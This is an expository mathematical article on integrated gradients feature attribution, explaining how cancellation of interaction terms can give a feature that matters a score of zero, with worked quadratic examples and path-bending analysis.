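# Cancellation in feature attribution: why integrated gradients can give an interacting feature a score of zero

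## How path attribution divides a change in output among features

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. The model is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a number. For example, the features might be the pixel intensities of a photograph and the output a score for "dog". An attribution method gives each feature a number for its share in the output on one particular input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, one of the best-known of these methods. Integrated gradients can give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output only in combination with others. This follows from the method's definition and can happen even when the scores are computed exactly.

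The methods treated here divide up the difference between the output at the input x and the output at a reference input b, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the baseline by the way people assign blame, comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They use an all-black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, such as the average of the data or a blurred copy of the image. The choice of baseline changes what the attributions explain. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, the explanation can credit only other features, including ones the applicant could change, such as a missing high school diploma.

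### The formula

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as feature i moves and the other features stay fixed. For a linear model such as f = 4·x1 + 2·x2, these rates are constant, and each feature's share is its rate times the distance it moved from the baseline. In most models the rates vary with the input, so dividing the change in output requires choosing a path from the baseline to the input and adding up each feature's many small contributions along it.

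Write the route as γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, γ(0) = b and γ(1) = x. Path attribution credits feature i with

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt,

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is moving at time t. Integrated gradients (IG) is the special case of the straight line, γ(t) = b + t·(x − b). Every feature then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − bᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t·(x − b)) dt.

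The score is the feature's change from baseline to input times its average partial derivative along the line between them. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over sample points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%. Because the score is multiplied by the feature's change, a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input scores zero regardless of how the model uses it. With a black baseline, for example, the black pixels of a blackbird score zero, a problem that Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022).

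The scores always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness. Along the path, the output depends only on t, so by the chain rule its rate of change is the sum, over all features, of ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t). Integrating the rate of change from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f(x) − f(b), and integrating each term of the sum gives that feature's score. The derivation does not require the path to be straight.

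Completeness requires some smoothness, and neural networks have corners. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) showed that the original paper's conditions were too weak, and proved completeness for functions of bounded steepness that are differentiable at almost every point of the path. Differentiability along the path is needed because a function such as max(x1, x2) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line x1 = x2, so the formula gives no scores along that line.

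People disagree about whether completeness is desirable. In the comments on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending IG as a way to measure connections between a network's layers, one commenter doubted that completeness was needed and thought no sensible method could deliver it. The reply was that numbers without some such bound hardly count as attributions. Completeness does give the scores a unit, since each one is an amount of output.

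### Interactions make the scores depend on the path

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For a smooth function f, features x1 and x2 interact if the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, is nonzero somewhere. This derivative measures how fast the slope of f with respect to x1 changes as x2 changes.

When features don't interact, the choice of path doesn't affect their scores. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) explain why in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*. If every mixed second derivative is zero, the function is a constant plus a sum of terms that each involve one feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, so the output's rate of change with respect to each feature depends on that feature alone. Each feature's score is then fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ), regardless of how the other features change along the path.

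The simplest function with an interaction is f = x1·x2, the area of a rectangle with width x1 and height x2. With (0,0) as the baseline and (2,3) as the input, there are 6 units of area to divide. The rate for x1 is x2, the rate for x2 is x1, and the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere.

On the straight line, the point at time t is (2t, 3t). Feature x1 increases at speed 2, and the output's partial derivative with respect to x1 is 3t, so x1 gets a score of ∫₀¹ 2·3t dt = 3. Feature x2 increases at speed 3, and the partial derivative with respect to x2 is 2t, so x2 also gets a score of 3.

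If x1 moves all the way first, the width grows from 0 to 2 while the height is still 0. The area stays at 0, so x1 gets a score of 0. The height then grows from 0 to 3 with the width already at 2, which raises the area to 6, so x2 gets a score of 6. If x2 moves first, the scores are (6, 0) instead of (0, 6), even though the function, baseline and input are the same.

Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with a drawing of the unit square, and the same drawing works for the rectangle here. The score of x1 is the area under the path, and the score of x2 is the area above it. A path along the bottom edge has no area under it, so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 6. Bending the path can produce any split between (0, 6) and (6, 0), and all of them satisfy completeness. The rectangle's area is zero if either its width or its height is zero, so the function itself gives no reason to call one split correct.

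A one-at-a-time path moves each feature fully from its baseline value to its input value before changing the next. With n features there are n! such paths, one for each order. The baseline Shapley value is the average of their scores. In the rectangle example, it is the average of (0, 6) and (6, 0), which is (3, 3). Sundararajan and Najmi explain that IG follows the inner diagonal of a box, whereas the baseline Shapley value averages over paths along the edges.

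IG and the Shapley average agree on the rectangle, but they can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line, x1 is always the smaller, so IG attributes the whole change to it and the scores are (1, 0). On a one-at-a-time path, the minimum stays at 0 until the second feature moves, so the feature that moves last gets the whole change, and averaging over both orders gives (½, ½). They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to the Shapley average is stronger. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, and the one-at-a-time paths pass through inputs that mix baseline pixels with real ones, which may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

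### Properties of the scores

The function alone does not determine the scores, so much of the literature lists properties that an attribution method should have. Completeness is one, and four others appear often.

Path attribution is *linear*, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. It is linear because derivatives and integrals are, so we can score a polynomial term by term.

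A feature gets zero if the function does not depend on it (the *dummy* property), because its partial derivative is zero everywhere and so the integral is also zero.

*Symmetry* requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in both the baseline and the input. For x1·x2 explained at (1,1) from (0,0), the straight line gives (½, ½), which satisfies symmetry. A path that changes one feature at a time gives (0, 1) or (1, 0), depending on which feature changes first, and so violates it. Averaging over both orders gives (½, ½) again. Symmetry does not apply to the 2-by-3 rectangle because the input values differ.

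*Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the condition to rule out methods that use only the gradient at the input. In their example, a function of one feature rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so a pure gradient method gives x a score of zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, x = 0. IG gives x a score of 1 because its path from the baseline to the input includes the sloping part.

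Sensitivity guarantees a non-zero score only when exactly one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes. For IG, this follows from completeness, because the features that did not move get zero and the one that did must receive the whole difference. (Lundstrom and colleagues add that this step works for paths on which no feature ever reverses direction, but can fail for attribution methods in general.) When two or more features differ, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so any one of them can be zero, as x1's score was on the path that moved the width first. In their introduction, Sarpong and Commey describe sensitivity as requiring a non-zero score for any feature that changes the prediction. This leaves out the condition that only one feature differs, which their formal statement includes. A reader who takes the introduction literally will expect IG to rule out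 zero scores for such features, but IG too can give zero to a feature with an interaction.

### From telephone bills to neural networks

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley worked out the mathematics before it was used on neural networks, in a 1974 book on games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009), Billera, Heath and Raanan first applied the theory to cost sharing in 1978, to set telephone rates that would divide the cost of a service fairly among its users. Cornell University adopted the scheme for its internal telephone bills, as Samet and Tauman report in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (1982).

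When integrated gradients (IG) is used to share costs, the features are quantities of goods, the function is the cost of producing them, and the baseline is zero production. The price of a good is its marginal cost, averaged evenly along the straight line from zero production to the full output, and its IG score is that price times its quantity. Samet and Tauman proved that a short list of axioms permits any non-negative weighting of marginal costs along this line. Putting all the weight on the end point gives ordinary marginal-cost pricing, which corresponds to using the gradient at the input. Only the even weighting also satisfies completeness, which here means that revenue equals cost.

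Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that every cost-sharing method that satisfies completeness, additivity (a version of linearity) and dummy is an average of path methods over monotone paths. These paths need not follow the diagonal, but each feature moves in only one direction along them. The average may put all its weight on one path, as IG does, or spread it over n! paths, as the baseline Shapley value does, or over infinitely many.

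Sundararajan and colleagues applied this to neural networks and made two claims, both of which turned out to be too strong. They claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same scores). They also claimed that IG is the only path method that respects symmetry.

The claim about path methods relies on Friedman's theorem, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that shares are never negative. But a network's output often falls as its inputs grow. Lundstrom and colleagues found a path that doubles back on itself and has all the listed properties, but gives a negative score for a function that never decreases, which no average of monotone paths can do. They add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the function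 never decreases on the way from baseline to input. With this axiom, Friedman's result extends to smooth networks. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the network's output non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracts the linear part.

Lerma and Lucas constructed a counterexample to the uniqueness of IG. Their path is a straight line when two features have the same start value and the same end value, and a curve otherwise. Symmetry applies only when those values match, so the path never violates it. On the 2-by-3 rectangle, it gives scores of 19/6 and 17/6, whereas the straight line gives 3 and 3. Lerma and Lucas consider the construction artificial and don't see it as a reason to abandon straight lines.

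Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved the uniqueness result again in several ways. The easiest proof to follow starts from monotone path methods and assumes symmetry and that scores don't depend on units, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Units can always be chosen so that every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1. These features then have the same start and end values, so symmetry requires them to change at the same rate, which makes the path a straight line.

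Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other three derivations of IG do not assume a single path. The first requires scores to be proportional to feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that IG splits the output of 216 into 180 and 36, which matches the 5 to 1 ratio of the features, while the baseline Shapley value splits it into 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this axiom looks more natural for investors dividing a return than for the inputs of a network. The second derivation requires that if one feature's partial derivative is smaller than another's everywhere, its score per unit of change in the feature is no larger. The third prescribes the scores for products of powers and extends them to other functions by approximation. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2 with a zero baseline, IG gives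 x1 a share of 100/101, in line with the exponents, while the baseline Shapley value gives each feature half.

This does not make IG the right method for every purpose, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. The path attribution formula is better justified than the choice of a straight-line path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that a set of axioms permits only this formula once a suitably regular path is fixed, which leaves the choice of path open to debate.

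## How a quadratic function produces a zero score

A quadratic function is the sum of a constant, multiples of single features, multiples of their squares, and multiples of products of two features. The products make quadratics the simplest functions with interactions. For a quadratic, the integral in the IG formula reduces to one partial derivative at one point, which makes it easy to see what must cancel for a score to be zero.

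### The midpoint rule

Write the quadratic as

f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ·xᵢ + Σᵢ qᵢ·xᵢ² + Σᵢ<ⱼ mᵢⱼ·xᵢ·xⱼ.

The coefficient aᵢ multiplies feature i, qᵢ multiplies its square, and mᵢⱼ multiplies its product with feature j. The partial derivative for feature i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = aᵢ + 2qᵢ·xᵢ + Σⱼ mᵢⱼ·xⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other features. No feature appears here to a power higher than one, so the partial derivative changes at a constant rate along the straight line from baseline to input. A quantity that changes at a constant rate has an average equal to its value halfway. IG multiplies the average by the feature's displacement, xᵢ − bᵢ, which gives the midpoint rule:

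IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ((b + x)/2).

One evaluation of the gradient, at the point halfway between baseline and input, is enough for all the scores.

Numerical analysts also use this rule, the midpoint rule, to approximate integrals. According to *Elementary numerical methods for double integrals* (2019), its error depends on the slope of the quantity being integrated, multiplied by a weight that is positive on the first half of the interval and equally negative on the second. If the slope is constant, the two halves cancel and the rule is exact. Otherwise, it is usually only approximate. For f = x1²·x2, with input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), IG gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3, but the midpoint rule gives 1/2 and 1/4, which do not add up to the output of 1. The results below are therefore exact for quadratics and approximate for smooth functions that are nearly quadratic between the baseline and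 the input.

The partial derivative at the midpoint of the path is also the mean of its values at the baseline and the input. A feature whose value differs between the baseline and the input therefore scores zero exactly when its partial derivatives at those two points are equal and opposite, or both zero.

When the baseline is a quadratic function's minimum, every partial derivative there is zero. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) proves that the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input is then a scaled copy of the gradient at the input. The scaling factor is one half if the integral is exact. A feature whose partial derivative is zero at the input therefore gets an IG score of zero, even though Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to avoid the zeros that come from looking only at the gradient at the input.

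### What the score adds up

With a baseline of zero, the halfway point is x/2, and the midpoint rule expands to

IGᵢ = aᵢ·xᵢ + qᵢ·xᵢ² + ½·Σⱼ mᵢⱼ·xᵢ·xⱼ.

The score is the feature's linear term, plus its squared term, plus half of each interaction it takes part in. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, divide a function's second-order Taylor expansion in the same way. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a polynomial built from its derivatives there. Each linear or squared term involves only one feature, so that feature gets the whole term. For an interaction, Deng and colleagues require only that the two features' shares add up to the whole term. IG divides a product according to the exponents, and in xᵢ·xⱼ both exponents are 1, so each feature gets half. Only the interaction part of the score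 depends on the path, and Ward and colleagues show that it changes in proportion to the area between the old path and the new one.

The same expansion works for any baseline. Replace each feature's value with its displacement dᵢ = xᵢ − bᵢ, and replace aᵢ with the partial derivative at the baseline:

IGᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(b)·dᵢ + qᵢ·dᵢ² + ½·Σⱼ mᵢⱼ·dᵢ·dⱼ.

A score of zero can therefore have three causes. First, the feature may have the same value in the input and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of x1·x2 at (1,1) with the baseline (1,0), where only x2 changes and the scores are (0, 1). Second, the function may not depend on the feature, in which case every part of the score is zero. Third, the feature may change and the function may depend on it, but the parts of the score add up to zero.

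Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, study what a score of zero means under different importance measures. They point out that a function can depend on a feature whose IG score is zero, because positive and negative derivatives along the path can cancel. In two of the three examples below, this happens without cancellation, because the feature's partial derivative is zero at every point on the path.

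### The squared difference

The squared difference f = (x1 − x2)² measures how far apart two numbers are. It expands to x1² + x2² − 2·x1·x2. The input to be explained is (1,1), and the baseline is (0,0).

Feature x1 has no linear term. Its squared term contributes 1² = +1, and its half of the interaction contributes ½·(−2)·1·1 = −1, so the two cancel. By symmetry, the same happens for x2, so IG gives (0, 0).

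The partial derivative of (x1 − x2)² is 2(x1 − x2) with respect to x1 and −2(x1 − x2) with respect to x2. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), both features equal t at time t, so both partial derivatives are zero along the whole line. For x1, the 2t from its squared term cancels the −2t from the interaction term at every point, so integrated gradients gives x1 a score of zero.

The output is zero everywhere on the line and rises on both sides. Changing x1 alone from 1 back to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so x1 matters at this input. But IG takes its partial derivatives only on this line, where they are zero.

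Raskutti and colleagues call a feature *pointwise null* at an input if the function's partial derivative with respect to it is zero there, and *locally null* if the function does not depend on it anywhere in some neighbourhood of the input. Local nullity implies pointwise nullity, but not the reverse. In the squared difference, x1 is pointwise null at every point on the line but locally null at none. Sampling more points on the line would not help, because the derivative is zero at each of them.

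### The signed product

The signed product is f = x1·x2, explained at (1,1) from the baseline (−1,−1). The output is 1 at both points, since (−1)·(−1) = 1. Along the straight line between them, it falls to 0 at (0,0) and then rises back to 1.

The partial derivative for x1 is x2, which goes from −1 at the baseline to +1 at the input. At time t it is 2t − 1, and x1 moves at speed 2, so x1's contribution builds up at the rate 2·(2t − 1) = 4t − 2. Over the first half of the line this adds up to

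∫₀^½ (4t − 2) dt = −½,

and over the second half to +½. The total is zero, as the midpoint rule predicts, because x2 is zero halfway. The same calculation applies to x2. During the first half, the two features together account for the fall of 1 in the output, and during the second half for the rise of 1.

In the signed product, unlike in the squared difference, x1 affects the output at almost every point of the line. Adding up the absolute values of its contributions would give 1 instead of 0. This difference matters for methods that try to separate positive and negative effects. Deng and colleagues review several that do so neuron by neuron, motivated by earlier findings that opposing effects can cancel and give a misleading explanation. Separating the signs along the line would recover two contributions of size ½ for each feature in the signed product, but none in the squared difference,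 because the partial derivative there is zero along the whole line.

The zero also depends on the baseline. From (0,0), the same function at the same input gives (½, ½), because the line covers only the second half of the original route, where both contributions are positive. In the expansion around (−1,−1), the partial derivative for x1 is −1 and the displacement is 2, so the first-order part of the score is −2. Half the interaction is ½·2·2 = +2, which cancels it. From (0,0), the first-order part is zero, so the score is just half the interaction, ½·1·1 = ½.

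The computed score may not be exactly zero. The summation formula that Sundararajan and colleagues give takes each sample at the end of its step, so it includes the input but leaves out the baseline. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* shows that, for a quadratic with S steps, the gradient at the input has a weight of (S + 1)/2S and the gradient at the baseline has a weight of (S − 1)/2S. For the signed product, this gives each feature a score of 2/S instead of zero, which is 0.1 with 20 steps and about 0.007 with 300. This summation error would disappear if the samples were taken at the middle of each step. The squared difference has no such error because every sample is zero.

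### The selector

The selector is f = x1·x2 + (1 − x1)·x3, explained at (1,1,1) from baseline (0,0,0). The output equals x2 when x1 is 1, x3 when x1 is 0, and a weighted average of the two when x1 is between 0 and 1.

The function expands to x3 + x1·x2 − x1·x3. Feature x1 has no linear or squared term, only an interaction with each of the other two features. It gets half of each interaction, +½ from x1·x2 and −½ from −x1·x3, so its score is zero. Feature x2 gets the other half of x1·x2, which is ½. Feature x3 gets 1 from its linear term and −½ from the other half of −x1·x3, so it also scores ½. The scores (0, ½, ½) add up to the output of 1.

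The partial derivative for x1 is x2 − x3, which is again zero along the whole line because x2 and x3 both equal t. The interactions of x1 with x2 and x3 cancel each other, whereas in the squared difference a feature's own term cancels its interaction.

Two partners' contributions can also cancel when the partial derivative is not zero along the whole line. In the same function, let x2 rise from 0 to 1 while x3 falls from 1 to 0, so that the baseline is (0,0,1) and the input is (1,1,0). The partial derivative for x1 is then 2t − 1, which is negative at first and then positive. Feature x1 still receives +½ from x2 and −½ from x3, but the running total returns to zero only at the end of the line. Which terms cancel is a separate question from where on the line they cancel.

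More generally, for the selector at the input (1, u, v) with a baseline of zero, x1 gets a score of (u − v)/2, which is half the difference between the two values it selects from. The other two features get u/2 and v/2. With u = 5 and v = 3, the scores are 1, 2.5 and 1.5. At (1,1,1) the two values are equal, so x1 gets a score of zero, and switching it from 1 to 0 would leave the output at 1. In the squared difference, by contrast, changing x1 alone does change the output.

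Someone who wants to know how the function computes its output could still object to these scores. At the input, x1 = 1 and the output equals x2, so a small change in x3 has no effect. But x3 gets half the credit, because near the start of the line x1 is close to 0 and the output depends mostly on x3. And x1 gets a score of zero, even though it determines which of x2 and x3 counts.

A reader cannot recover x1's role from the scores. The plain average (x2 + x3)/2 does not involve x1, yet it has the same scores, (0, ½, ½), for the same input and baseline. Similarly, the squared difference and the signed product have the same scores as a constant function. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, make the general point with a model that predicts bicycle rentals. If temperature changes how strongly wind speed affects the prediction, single-feature scores still exist,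 but nobody can detect the interaction from them. Scores for pairs of features do distinguish the selector from the average, because x1 scores +¼ with x2 and −¼ with x3 in the selector and zero with both in the average.

### How rare exact zeros are

The zero scores in these examples occur only at special inputs. For the squared difference with a baseline of zero, the midpoint rule gives x1 a score of x1·(x1 − x2) at any input. This score is zero only when x1 equals its baseline of zero or when x1 = x2. These inputs form two lines in the plane, which have no area.

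For other quadratics with a fixed baseline, a feature's score is also its displacement from the baseline times an expression that is linear in the input. The score is therefore zero on the flat surface where the displacement is zero, and usually on a second one where the linear expression is zero. These surfaces are planes with three features and hyperplanes with more. Each has zero volume, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of lying on one.

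A more general result holds for real-analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point, as polynomials, exponentials and sines do. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that, unless such a function is zero everywhere, the set where it is zero has zero volume and a dimension at least one lower than that of the space. If the model is real-analytic, a feature's IG score is a real-analytic function of the input, so the theorem also applies to the score.

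Mityagin's theorem also implies that a smooth model does not use a feature whose score, with the baseline fixed, is zero throughout a region with positive volume, although a zero score at a single input is little evidence of this. By the theorem, a score that is zero throughout such a region is zero at every input, including every point on each line from the baseline. The running total of the feature's contributions therefore stays at zero along each line, so on any line where the feature's value changes, the partial derivative with respect to the feature must be zero at every point. Since this holds for every such line, the function does not depend on the feature.

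Two conditions limit this argument. The first is smoothness. The function min(x1, x2) has a corner, so it is not real-analytic. From a baseline of (0,0), x2 scores zero at every positive input where x1 is smaller than x2, which is half of all positive inputs. The score is zero because the line from the baseline to the input stays in a region where x2 has no effect, not because contributions cancel. Neural networks built from rectified linear units, which return the larger of their input and zero, have many such corners.

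The other condition is that inputs vary continuously. If the features of the squared difference can only be 0 or 1, x1 differs from its baseline value at only two inputs. It scores 1 at (1,0) and 0 at (1,1), so exact cancellation can be common when features are binary.

Small scores are more common than exact zeros. Over the square between (0,0) and (1,1), x1's score in the squared difference ranges from −¼ to 1. If inputs are spread evenly over that square, about 8% of them give x1 a score within 0.01 of zero, and about 30% give it a score within 0.05. In some of these inputs x1 is close to its baseline value, but many lie in a band around the diagonal.

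At (2,1), which is off the diagonal, the terms no longer cancel, and the output is 1. Feature x1 gets 4 from its own squared term and −2 from its half of the interaction, for a score of 2. Feature x2 gets 1 and −2, for a score of −1. These scores make sense because raising x1 moves the two numbers apart, while raising x2 brings them closer together.

At (1.1, 1) the scores are

- x1: 1.21 − 1.1 = 0.11
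- x2: 1 − 1.1 = −0.10

The output is only 0.01, so each score is at least ten times as large in magnitude as the output. Near the diagonal, the scores shrink in proportion to the gap between the features, while the output shrinks in proportion to the square of the gap. Someone who compares the scores with each other or with the output would notice both features, but comparing them with scores at other inputs, such as the 2 and −1 at (2,1), might lead that person to dismiss both as negligible.

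Changing the function slightly has much the same effect as changing the input. For (x1 − 0.9·x2)² at (1,1), the scores are 0.10 and −0.09. Coefficients learned from data would rarely balance perfectly, so near-zero scores are a more realistic concern than scores of exactly zero.

### Why completeness and sensitivity still hold

In all three examples, the scores add up to the change in output, as completeness requires. That change is 0 for the squared difference and the signed product, and 1 for the selector. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output to see whether the numerical integral is accurate enough. This check tests only the total, so all three examples pass it when the integral is exact.

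Sensitivity requires nothing in these examples, because more than one feature differs from the baseline in each. When only one feature differs, IG satisfies it:

| Function | Baseline | Input | Change in output | Score of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | (0,1) | (1,1) | −1 | −1 |
| Signed product | (−1,1) | (1,1) | +2 | +2 |
| Selector | (0,1,0) | (1,1,0) | +1 | +1 |

Only x1 changes in each row, so its score equals the whole change in the output. When several features change, completeness implies only that at least one score is non-zero if the output changes, as Sarpong and Commey note. In the selector example, the output changes, and x2 and x3 have non-zero scores. In the other two examples, the output does not change, so every score can be zero.

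*Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) applies IG to a neural network that detects places where fast solar wind runs into slower wind, and its appendix describes sensitivity without the one-feature condition. The squared difference is a counterexample to that broader version. IG gives x1 a score of zero even though x1 differs from its baseline value and changing it alone changes the output by 1, whether the other feature is at its baseline value or its input value.

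## How the score changes when the path bends

For f = x1·x2 with a baseline of zero, the score of x1 is the area under the path, so raising the path increases the score by the area between the old and new paths. The same rule holds for other smooth functions if each piece of area is weighted by the mixed second derivative there. This rule can be used to calculate how much a zero score changes when the path bends, and to distinguish two kinds of zero that look the same in a list of scores.

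### The area formula

Draw x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis. Take two paths from the same baseline to the same input, one above the other, and suppose that both features only rise along them. Now consider a narrow vertical strip in which x1 rises by a small amount. Both paths cross the strip, the upper one at a larger value of x2. The partial derivative for x1 differs between the two crossings, and the difference is the mixed second derivative added up over the vertical gap. Multiplying by the width of the strip and summing over all strips gives

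(x1's score on the upper path) − (x1's score on the lower path) = ∬ ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 dx1 dx2,

where the integral covers the region between the paths. Vertical stretches of a path add nothing to x1's score, because x1 does not move there. By completeness, x2's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

This is a case of Green's theorem, which converts an integral around a closed loop into an integral over the area inside. The loop here goes out along one path and back along the other. The theorem also shows that bending the path to the left of the direction of travel adds the area integral to x1's score and bending it to the right subtracts it, whether the features rise or fall.

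Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, used the formula to compare paths several years before IG appeared. They were interested in problems such as dividing a change in an advertiser's spending between the number of clicks and the cost per click. They noted that a score depends only on which points the path passes through, so changing speed along the path does not affect it.

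If features may reverse direction, the scores can be arbitrarily large or small. For x1·x2, Lundstrom and colleagues describe a path that goes clockwise around the edge of the unit square n times before taking the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1). Each circuit encloses an area of 1 and moves one unit of score from x2 to x1, so the scores are (½ + n, ½ − n). Without reversals, the path must stay inside the rectangle that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners. If the mixed derivative has the same sign throughout that rectangle, the two paths that change one feature at a time give the highest and lowest possible scores.

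### Bending the path for the two zero examples

The squared difference, (x1 − x2)², has a mixed second derivative of −2 everywhere, and the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) gives scores of (0, 0). Moving x1 first takes the path along the bottom and right edges of the unit square, leaving a triangle of area ½ between the path and the straight line. Because the path lies below the line, we subtract −2 × ½ from x1's score, which raises it to 1 and makes the scores (1, −1).

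On a path that moves one feature at a time, each feature's score is the change in output while that feature moves. Raising x1 to 1 while x2 is still 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, and raising x2 then brings it back to 0, so the scores for (x1, x2) are (1, −1). Moving x2 first gives (−1, 1).

Smaller bends have smaller effects. The curve x2 = x1² encloses an area of 1/6 with the straight line, which gives scores of (1/3, −1/3). A staircase of ten equal steps, with x1 moving first in each, encloses ten small triangles with a total area of 1/20, which gives x1 a score of 0.1. As the steps get finer, the staircase approaches the straight line and the score approaches zero.

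The signed product, x1·x2 from (−1,−1) to (1,1), has a mixed second derivative of 1. The square now has sides of length 2, so the triangle on each side of the line has an area of 2. Moving x1 first gives scores of (−2, 2), because the output falls from 1 to −1 as x1 increases, then returns to 1 as x2 increases. Moving x2 first gives (2, −2).

Four outputs are enough to calculate the gap between x1's two one-at-a-time scores. With baseline (b1, b2) and input (x1, x2), the integral over the whole rectangle is

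f(x1, x2) − f(x1, b2) − f(b1, x2) + f(b1, b2).

This comes to 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for the squared difference and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for the signed product. In both examples, IG's score of zero is the midpoint of the range of scores that paths without reversals can produce. Because the mixed derivative is constant, equal areas on opposite sides of the line shift the score by equal and opposite amounts, so the average over the two one-at-a-time paths is also zero.

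### More than two features

Ward and colleagues extend the argument to three features with Stokes' theorem, which does for surfaces in space what Green's theorem does for flat regions. For x1's score, they use a vector field with ∂f/∂x1 as its first component and zero for the other two. The difference between two paths then depends on the field's curl, which measures how much the field circulates around each point. The curl's only non-zero components are the mixed second derivatives of x1 with x2 and with x3, up to a sign. This is why x1's score does not depend on the path if both are zero everywhere, and why a bend within a given plane shifts the score in proportion to area if they are constant. (Ward and colleagues write the interaction part as a double sum of mᵢⱼ·xᵢ·xⱼ, which includes each pair twice. The mixed derivative is therefore mᵢⱼ + mⱼᵢ rather than their mᵢⱼ, but the proportionality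 still holds.)

Stokes' theorem does not apply to functions with jumps, so Ward and colleagues use the linearity, dummy and completeness axioms to give a separate proof of path independence for sums of one-feature functions.

Cheng (2026) proves the converse for smooth functions in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, which studies how to explain why a system ranks one item above another, with one item as the baseline. If a feature's score is the same on every path between every two points, then all mixed second derivatives involving that feature are zero. The condition has to cover every path because two particular paths can give the same score when positive and negative parts of the mixed derivative cancel over the area between them.

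With several features, Cheng's formula has one area term for each feature that interacts with the one being scored. For the selector, x1·x2 + (1 − x1)·x3, the mixed derivative of x1 is +1 with x2 and −1 with x3. Suppose the features move in the order x2, x1, x3. In the plane of x1 and x2, the path runs above the diagonal and adds ½ to x1's score. In the plane of x1 and x3, it runs below the diagonal, which also adds ½ because the mixed derivative is negative. The score of x1 rises from 0 to 1 because x1 now moves while x2 is 1 and x3 is 0, so it switches the output from 0 to 1. If x1 moves first instead, the two terms are −½ and +½, and its score remains zero even though the path is far from straight.

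### Cancelled contributions and missed regions

In the earlier example of min(x1, x2), a feature scored zero because the straight line never entered the region where that feature affects the output. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) gives another such function, max(x1, x2 − 1), explained at (3, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line, x1 and x2 are equal, so x1 is always larger than x2 − 1 and the output equals x1. IG therefore gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of 0.

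If x2 moves first, it rises from 0 to 3 while x1 is 0, and the output rises from 0 to 2. Feature x1 then rises from 0 to 3, but the output does not change until x1 passes 2, so x1 gets only 1. The scores are (1, 2).

| Function | Straight line | x1 first | x2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Signed product | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| max(x1, x2 − 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |

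The area formula has to be applied carefully here because the function has a crease along the line x2 = x1 + 1. The function is linear on either side of the crease, so the mixed second derivative is zero there. The path still affects the scores because the partial derivative for x1 drops from 1 to 0 as the path crosses the crease upwards. The whole interaction therefore lies on the crease. For every unit x1 moves while the path is above the crease, its score is one unit lower than on the straight line. When x2 moves first, x1 moves two units above the crease, so its score falls from 3 to 1.

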